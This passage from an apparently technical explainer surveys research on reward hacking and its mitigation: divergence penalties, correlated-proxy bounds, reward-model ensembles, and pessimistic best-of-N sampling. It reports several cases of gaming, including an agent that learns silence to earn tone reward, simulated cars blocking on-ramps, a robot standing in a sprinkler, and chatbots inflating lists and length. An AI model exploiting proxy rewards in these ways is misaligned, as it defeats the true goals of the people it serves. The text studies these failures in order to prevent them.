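The arguments above assume that π₀ is the policy people trust. In practice, π₀ is often a model that predicts what trusted people would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that closeness to the model doesn't guarantee closeness to the people. Suppose the hospital's schedulers would never cancel a whole day's appointments, but a model that imitates them well gives this a probability of 0.005. An agent that copies the model exactly has a KL divergence of 0 from it, but an infinite KL divergence from the schedulers,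 because it sometimes does something they would never do.

An imitator can't easily avoid such mistakes in new situations. A Bayesian imitator averages over many hypotheses about how the trusted people behave and gives more prior weight to those with shorter programs. Every hypothesis has a twin that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event occurs, and then predicts behavior that nearly maximizes the proxy. If the twin's program is Δ bits longer, the twin has at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. Data from before the event can't reduce that ratio, because both hypotheses predict the same behavior up to that point.

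Once the event occurs, the agent can switch to maximizing the proxy for a total penalty of at most Δ bits. If Δ is 20, the penalty is at most about 14 nats, however long the agent continues. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this number falls extremely slowly.

An experiment tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral as both imitator and reference policy. The agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when a simulated student's replies had a positive tone. Its KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation could not exceed a fixed limit. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing and an empty reply counted as neutral. With a limit of 10 nats, it did this only some of the time.

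A budget of 10 nats roughly allows behavior that the reference policy shows once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly responds to a student with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent was much further from human teachers than from the model of them. Another language model preferred Mixtral's own transcripts to the agent's 85 percent of the time at 10 nats and 89 percent at 20. Spreading the same total budget over a longer conversation didn't make the agent's silence rarer, because most of its KL divergence came at the start. A small KL divergence per token can therefore be misleading.

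The experiment supports the claim that an agent can, with only a small penalty, push an imitator into simple behavior that people would hardly ever show. It doesn't test the claim that proxy-maximizing behavior is usually simple, and the theorem concerns an idealized imitator that no computer could run.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it. If these hypotheses include a correct one about the trusted people, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than those people do. A KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the people. The imitator's probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with a probability equal to the shortfall. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator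 for a large model, and the method still depends on having a correct hypothesis among those considered.

### Using the correlation between proxy and truth

The chi-squared bound depends on σ, the size of the proxy's error in familiar behavior, which designers may not know. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies*, start instead from the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy. They count a policy as reward hacking if it was optimized for such a proxy and earns less true reward than the reference policy.

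Let G be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the proxy under the reference policy. Measured in the same way, the gain in true reward is at least

(1/r) × (G − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

The proof applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. An agent can maximize the resulting bound without seeing the true reward by maximizing the proxy minus a multiple of √χ². The multiple falls as the correlation between the proxy and the true reward rises.

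For an agent that acts repeatedly, the divergence compares occupancy measures, which give the share of time a policy spends taking each action in each state. RLHF normally compares only the probabilities of actions in each state the agent reaches. A system that gives a diabetic patient slightly too little insulin at every step may keep its action probabilities close to those of the reference policy while the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost every penalty based on action probabilities alone fails to guarantee an improvement in true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single response to each prompt, the two comparisons are the same.

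They tested the penalties on five tasks:

- In the traffic task, self-driving cars merge onto a highway. The proxy uses average speed where the true reward uses commuting time, and cars trained on the proxy alone block the on-ramp so that highway traffic moves faster.
- The pandemic task is to set lockdown rules, with a proxy that omits their political cost.
- In the glucose task, the system gives insulin, and its proxy counts the cost of treatment rather than the risk to health.
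- A robot in a small grid world waters tomatoes, but its proxy also rewards standing in a sprinkler, from where every plant appears watered.
- In the chatbot task, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward.

The table gives the true reward for the best penalty strength in each case.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
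|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Policies trained on the proxy without a penalty did much worse than the reference policy in all five tasks. Those trained with the chi-squared occupancy penalty beat the reference policy in every task, while the usual KL penalty made almost no difference in the pandemic task and no improvement in the glucose task. However, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strength using the true reward, which a designer normally can't see.

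### The worst reward with a given correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng, in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply maximin to every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy. They put these functions on a common scale by giving each a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The reference policy then scores 0 under all of them, and the worst-case score of any other policy is

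r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²).

The formula has a geometric explanation. Any reward function in the set is r times the normalized proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The policy's departure from the reference has squared length χ², of which G² lies in the direction of the proxy, where the agent gains. The adversary can use only the other χ² − G², and does so by pointing the remainder directly against that part of the departure.

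The worst case is above 0 if r × G exceeds the second term. Squaring both sides and collecting the terms in G² gives the condition

G² > (1 − r²) × χ².

For a policy with G = 1 and χ² = 3, both bounds guarantee a gain only when r exceeds √(2/3), or about 0.82. The new bound is tighter at other values of r. At r = 0.9 it guarantees a gain of 0.28, compared with 0.27 under the earlier bound, and at r = 0.5 it allows a loss of 0.72, compared with 1.

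Some policies improve on the reference for any positive correlation. If the hospital multiplies each plan's reference probability by its U1 score and rescales, it uses A in 2.5 percent of weeks, B in 24 percent and C in 73.5 percent. It then departs from the schedulers only in the direction of the proxy, so G² equals χ². The average score under U3 rises from 27.8 to 33.0, even though the correlation between U1 and U3 is only 0.28. Most of this gain comes from eliminating the weeks in which the hospital does nothing. Larger proxy gains require the hospital to shift probability in ways for which the correlation doesn't guarantee an improvement.

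### Results of the max-min method

Liu and colleagues used the same five tasks. Their main baseline was ORPO, the chi-squared occupancy method of Laidlaw and colleagues. They also ran ORPO with more training for the network that estimates the divergence and, in the chatbot task only, an ensemble of reward models. They trained their own method with values of r from 0.1 to 0.9 and picked the value with the best worst-case result.

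| Task | Chosen r | True reward, reference | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (true rewards in thousands) | 0.9 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
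| Chatbot | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The max-min method had a better worst case than ORPO in every task, often by a very large factor. ORPO had the higher true reward in the traffic, tomato and chatbot tasks, but it had an advantage because its designers used the true reward to choose its settings. With more training for its divergence estimate, however, ORPO had the best worst case in the tomato task, at −1.09.

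An agent that copied the reference policy would score 0, and every worst-case score in the table is below that. So none of these policies is guaranteed to improve on the reference, even if the chosen r is correct. A policy that solved the max-min problem could not score below 0, so the training must have stopped well short of the solution. The method greatly reduced the possible damage, but the evidence that its policies are better than the reference comes from the true rewards in these tests, not from the theorem.

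A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights, which greatly limits the rewards an adversary can choose. The worst-case score rose to 0.20 in the traffic task and 0.65 in the pandemic task when the adversary could use only the proxy's features. When it used the true reward's features, including ones missing from the proxy, the scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17, so the guarantee did not hold when the list of features was wrong.

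### An unknown correlation

The true r is usually unknown, and choosing the value with the best worst-case result doesn't measure it. The choice strongly affects performance. In the traffic task, max-min training beat the reference policy's true reward at only two of the nine values of r, 0.3 and 0.4. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value, but in the pandemic and glucose tasks only values of 0.7 and above beat the reference.

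Being wrong about r also weakens the protection. The traffic policy trained with r = 0.3 has a worst-case score of −268 if the correlation really is 0.3, but −2,795 if it is 0.1. They suggest that a future method could minimize the largest regret across all values of r instead of relying on one.

Designers could also estimate r by having people judge the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's behavior. Suppose 100 such judgments give a correlation of 0.85. The standard 95 percent interval runs from about 0.78 to 0.90, so 100 judgments are too few to show that r exceeds the 0.82 required in the example above. About 320 judgments with the same correlation would be enough.

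Rare disasters make this estimate less reliable than the interval suggests. More often than not, a year of the schedulers' records contains no week of plan A. If the other plans appear in their usual proportions, the correlation between U1 and U3 in such a year is 0.74, while the true correlation is 0.28.

### Where the reference policy never goes

The correlation r is computed only over states and actions that the reference policy reaches, so the true reward elsewhere could be arbitrarily bad without changing r. In theory, the KL and chi-squared penalties both address this by becoming infinite for any policy that goes there.

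In practice, agents estimate the chi-squared penalty using a network trained to distinguish the new policy's behavior from the reference policy's, and the network makes errors. In the traffic task, ORPO spent about 0.04 percent of its time in situations where the network detected no visits by the reference policy, while the max-min policy spent none. Liu and colleagues exclude these situations from the worst-case scores because a single one could make the score arbitrarily low. The network detected no such situations in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but they warn that it may have missed them.

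If the booking system produces a plan that the schedulers have never used, an exact penalty rules it out, however good it is. An estimated penalty may allow the plan, and then neither the chi-squared bound nor the correlation protects the hospital.

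## Pessimism about learned reward models

A divergence penalty applies when a policy departs from familiar behavior, whether or not the proxy is wrong about the new behavior. Another approach lowers each option's score according to how uncertain that score is. Researchers have developed this kind of pessimism mostly for language models, whose proxy objective is usually a reward model learned from human judgments.

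### Learning from comparisons

To build a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train a neural network to give that answer the higher score. Under the usual Bradley-Terry model, people prefer an answer with score r₁ to one with score r₂ with probability

1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)).

A 2-point lead for the first answer means that 88 percent of people would choose it. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

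Training on pairwise comparisons uses only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so a reward model that adds 5 to every score for one prompt fits the data equally well. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that this becomes a problem when developers compare scores from several reward models, since the lowest score may only reflect a different zero point. They add a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

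The reward model learns from a fixed set of answers, but a language model trained on its scores starts to produce different ones. Under a KL penalty with weight λ, overrating an answer by e points multiplies its odds relative to a correctly scored answer by exp(e/λ). An error of 3 points multiplies the odds by about 20 if λ is 1, and by about 400 if λ is 0.5. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, find the same exponential pattern in the gap between optimizing the proxy and optimizing the true reward.

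### Three ways to combine an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same task. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways of combining the scores r₁, …, r_K that its members give an answer:

- the mean, μ = (r₁ + … + r_K)/K
- the minimum, which is the lowest of the K scores
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, μ − cσ², where σ² is the average squared distance of the scores from μ and c sets the strength of the penalty.

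Averaging the ensemble's scores isn't pessimistic, because one member with a large enough error can still make an answer rank first. Taking the minimum score prevents this if at least one member doesn't overrate the answer. The variance rule lowers an answer's score when the members disagree about it.

Coste and colleagues tested the rules on models that are small by current standards. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters to label answers to 46,000 prompts. They then trained five smaller reward models on these labels, each with a different random seed. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the labels, because human raters disagree about that often.

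In one study, 44-million-parameter reward models chose the best of up to 12,500 answers. Ensembles improved the final score over a single reward model by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. True quality never fell as the number of answers grew under the minimum or the variance rule, but it did fall under the mean rule when the labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules reduced the decline in quality, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed the rest. With a single reward model, preventing the decline took a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. With noisy labels, disagreement among the ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on their mean score, but only about 20 percent under the variance rule. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean was drifting toward answers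 whose scores were unreliable.

These results are encouraging, but the large model both labeled the data and judged the results. The labels contained random mistakes but no systematic ones, so the test did not cover situations like that of a hospital whose raters overlook missed urgent cases.

### Errors that ensembles missed

Eisenstein and colleagues used real preference data and more varied ensembles. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

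The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, their choices differed more than half the time. Measuring held-out accuracy therefore did not reveal these large differences.

In a Reddit summarization task judged by a larger reward model, summaries chosen by a single reward model of the largest size tested beat the starting model's summaries 85.3 percent of the time. The win rate was 87.3 percent for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 90 percent for one whose members were pretrained differently. Among the rules for combining an ensemble's scores, the mean was usually at or near the top and the minimum did worst overall, so the minimum's extra caution brought little benefit here.

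Eisenstein and colleagues also found five ways in which policies exploited every member of an ensemble at once. In the training data for a helpful assistant, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning, roughly 50 percent of the assistant's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

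Averaging couldn't correct these errors because all the models in the ensemble rewarded the same features. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but poorly far from the training data, where every model may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The model used to judge the answers can share the error too. A language model that had not seen the preference data detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model, which had trained on it.

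### One formula for all three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from a single formula. They treat the reward of an answer as uncertain, with a probability distribution p. For an ensemble, p gives each member's score the same probability. As in Hansen and Sargent's rule, an adversary may replace p with another distribution q at a price of β × KL(q, p), so the answer is worth

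min over q of { E_q[r] + β × KL(q, p) }.

To solve this, let Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and let q\* be the distribution p(r) × exp(−r/β)/Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = −β log Z − β log(q\*(r)/p(r)). Substituting this for r turns the quantity in braces into

−β log Z + β × KL(q, q\*).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when q equals q\*. The minimum therefore has the same form as in Hansen and Sargent's rule,

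r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)],

which Hahami and colleagues call the effective reward. It can also be written as a series,

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …,

where κ₃ is the average cubed distance from the mean and shows how lopsided the distribution is. As β grows without limit, the adversary can't afford to change anything and r̃ becomes the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score and r̃ becomes the minimum. If p is normal, the series stops after the second term, which gives the variance rule with c = 1/(2β).

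A Bayesian derivation in the same paper gives an optimistic counterpart, β log E_p[exp(r/β)], which is at least as high as the mean. Uncertainty about a reward is therefore not in itself a reason to lower its estimate. Justifying the pessimistic version requires also assuming that errors are likely to be harmful, which is reasonable when a policy is being optimized for high scores.

### An ensemble that splits eight to two

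Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 5 points and the other two give it 1. The mean is 4.2, the minimum is 1 and the variance is 2.56. The table compares the exact effective reward with the variance rule, using c = 1/(2β).

| β | Effective reward | Variance rule | Adversary's weight on the low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.06 | 4.07 | 27% |
| 2 | 3.35 | 3.56 | 65% |
| 1 | 2.54 | 2.92 | 93% |
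| 0.5 | 1.80 | 1.64 | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 1.32 | −2.20 | nearly 100% |

For β of 1 or 2, the variance rule is not pessimistic enough because it doesn't account for how lopsided the scores are. For β below 0.4, it gives the answer a lower score than any member does. (This threshold uses Coste and colleagues' variance, which divides by K. Dividing by K − 1, as Hahami and colleagues do, moves it to 0.44.) At β = 0.2, the rule would rank the answer below a second one that all ten members score at 0, even though every member scores the first answer higher. The exact formula avoids this because it never falls below the lowest member's score.

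Small ensembles also estimate the variance poorly. If the scores are normally distributed, the typical relative error of the estimate with K members is √(2/(K − 1)), or 71 percent for five members and 47 percent for ten. Reducing it to 10 percent would take 201 members. In the example, if a fifth of the reward models the developers could have trained would score the answer low, an ensemble of five has a 33 percent chance of containing none of them. The estimated variance is then zero, and the answer keeps its full 5 points.

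Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles because the later terms of the series are even harder to estimate. This seems sensible when the penalty is mild. With a strong penalty, a developer could at least stop the score from falling below the lowest score in the ensemble.

Setting c from β also requires the uncertainty to be calibrated, so that a reward estimate with a standard deviation of 1 is typically wrong by about 1 point. Comparison data make this difficult because a preference that a rater holds with 51 percent confidence gets the same label as one held with 99 percent confidence. Hahami and colleagues suggest recording the rater's confidence and training with a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities.

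### Pessimism in best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling limits how much more likely any one answer can become, but the limit loosens as N grows. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-N comes close to the highest reward achievable for a given KL divergence, while three common training methods fell well short. Because best-of-N searches so efficiently, the quality of the reward model matters a great deal.

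Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be the root mean squared error of the reward model on the base model's own answers. Let C be one plus the chi-squared divergence of some better policy from the base model, so that a low C means the base model already gives good answers fairly often. Apart from constant factors, best-of-N falls short of the better policy by at most

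C × log(1/ε)/N + ε√N.

The first part shrinks as N grows because the sample is more likely to include a good answer. The second part grows because the sample also includes more answers that the reward model badly overrates. Huang and colleagues prove that this growth does occur in some cases. With ε = 0.01, the second part is 0.1 when N is 100. When N is 10,000, it is 1, which is the whole range of the reward.

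Their alternative applies a chi-squared penalty of strength β to the choice among the sampled answers. It accepts an answer with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, and rejects everything below. With enough samples, its shortfall is at most about

ε√C + βC + ε²/β,

however many more answers it draws. With ε = 0.01 and C = 4, the best β is ε/√C = 0.005, and the three parts add up to 0.06. If β is ten times too high or too low, the total is 0.22. Setting β well therefore requires knowing the average size of the reward model's error and how well the base model covers good answers. Developers can estimate the error from a labeled sample, but C depends on a better policy that they don't have.

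Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, using the language model Phi-3-Mini and up to 8,192 answers per problem. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to taking a single answer.

| Reward model | Best-of-N | Pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 12.1 | 12.0 |
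| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 13.1 | 12.4 |

Pessimism prevented a loss with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two strongest. Many of the differences on this and two other sets of problems were not statistically significant, even though Huang and colleagues used the best β for each comparison.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

The chi-squared penalty does not account for where the reward model is likely to be wrong. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower each answer's score according to how unfamiliar it looks. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers from the language model. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike its training data, so they subtract a multiple of its squared prediction error from the reward.

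They trained the network only on GSM8K and tested it there and on two harder problem sets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when each method chose from 512 samples.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Familiarity alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

The combined method beat the reward model alone every time. But on the two harder sets, choosing the most familiar answer without the reward model worked even better. Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In an example from the paper, the reward model favored a long wrong answer that didn't follow the required format, while the familiarity score favored a short correct one that did.

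Larger prediction networks predicted the features with about half the error of smaller ones, but led to slightly fewer correct answers. Yu and colleagues think this is because the larger networks also predicted the features of unfamiliar answers too well.

Their theorem assumes that the reward model scores familiar features exactly correctly and makes errors only on unfamiliar ones. In a simple case, the true reward is x and the reward model gives x + bz, where z is an unfamiliar feature. If x and z are independent standard normal variables, best-of-N gets only 1/√(1 + b²) of the true reward available, or 71 percent when b is 1. Subtracting at least b × |z| from the reward model's score ensures that no answer is overrated, and the remaining shortfall no longer grows with N. The developer has to know roughly how large b is, and the penalty does not correct errors in x.

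### Checking the highest scores against outcomes

Developers can also test the reward model on answers whose true quality they know. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, rank the answers to each prompt by score and let Q(u) be the average true reward at quantile u. The expected true reward of best-of-N is then

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du.

The highest-scoring of N answers falls in the top 1 percent of scores about 10 percent of the time when N is 10, 47 percent when N is 64 and 99 percent when N is 500. An error confined to that top 1 percent would hardly affect an average over all answers, but it could make a system that samples 500 of them perform badly. Gui and colleagues prove that more sampling can reduce true quality only if Q decreases somewhere.

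One study tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 pairings of model and task, the four answers that the reward model scored highest were worse than average. All six involved writing code. Using one 340-billion-parameter reward model to choose among the 32 answers lowered accuracy on the code task by 7.6 percentage points compared with picking an answer at random.

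They then used half the data to choose a limit on N and the other half to test it. Compared with always sampling 32 answers, the limit raised accuracy by about 9 points in the six bad combinations and by less than 1 point across all 65. A reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs predicted where a limit would help almost as well as the top scores did. The spread of the scores alone predicted this worse than guessing, so developers can't use the score distribution in place of labeled outcomes. The test covers only values of N up to the number of labeled answers per prompt.

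### When neither disagreement nor unfamiliarity marks the error

If each ensemble member's error on an answer is b + eᵢ, where b is the same for every member and the eᵢ are independent with mean zero and variance v, then the mean of K members has an expected squared error of b² + v/K. With b = 3 and v = 1, this is 9.2 for five members and 9.01 for a hundred. Disagreement among the members measures v and is unaffected by b. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove the corresponding result for whole policies. If the members' errors are unbiased, the result of optimizing the ensemble approaches that of optimizing the true reward as the ensemble grows, but shared errors persist.

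Unfamiliarity can reveal some of these shared errors. The hospital's schedulers use plan A in only 1 percent of weeks, so a penalty on unfamiliar options might rule it out even if all the reward models score it highly. But the penalty is applied to one option at a time. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, a single list from the assistant would seem familiar, since 8 percent of the training answers were lists. Only the overall share of lists, which had risen to half of all answers, was unfamiliar.

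If the training data contain the error, both signals can fail. Suppose the hospital's staff compare many past schedules, including plenty of weeks with plan A, and judge them only by the number of patients seen. Ten reward models trained on these comparisons would all learn something close to U1. They would all rank plan A highest, and plan A would resemble the training data. Collecting more comparisons from the same staff would reduce the models' uncertainty without correcting the error.

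Labels from people who notice different things can make disagreement informative again. Suppose one of the ten reward models learns from nurses who track missed urgent cases, so it scores the plans by U3, while the other nine use U1. If all ten share a common scale, the combined scores are:

| Plan | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.01 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, aggressive | 70 | −200 | −11 |
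| B, moderate | 65 | 20 | 62.8 |
| C, current practice | 49.5 | 45 | 49.5 |
| N, do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean still picks A, but the variance rule now picks B and the minimum picks C. With ten copies of U1, all three rules would have picked A. A single model trained on different labels therefore changes the choice under both pessimistic rules, but someone at the hospital has to ask the nurses for those labels.
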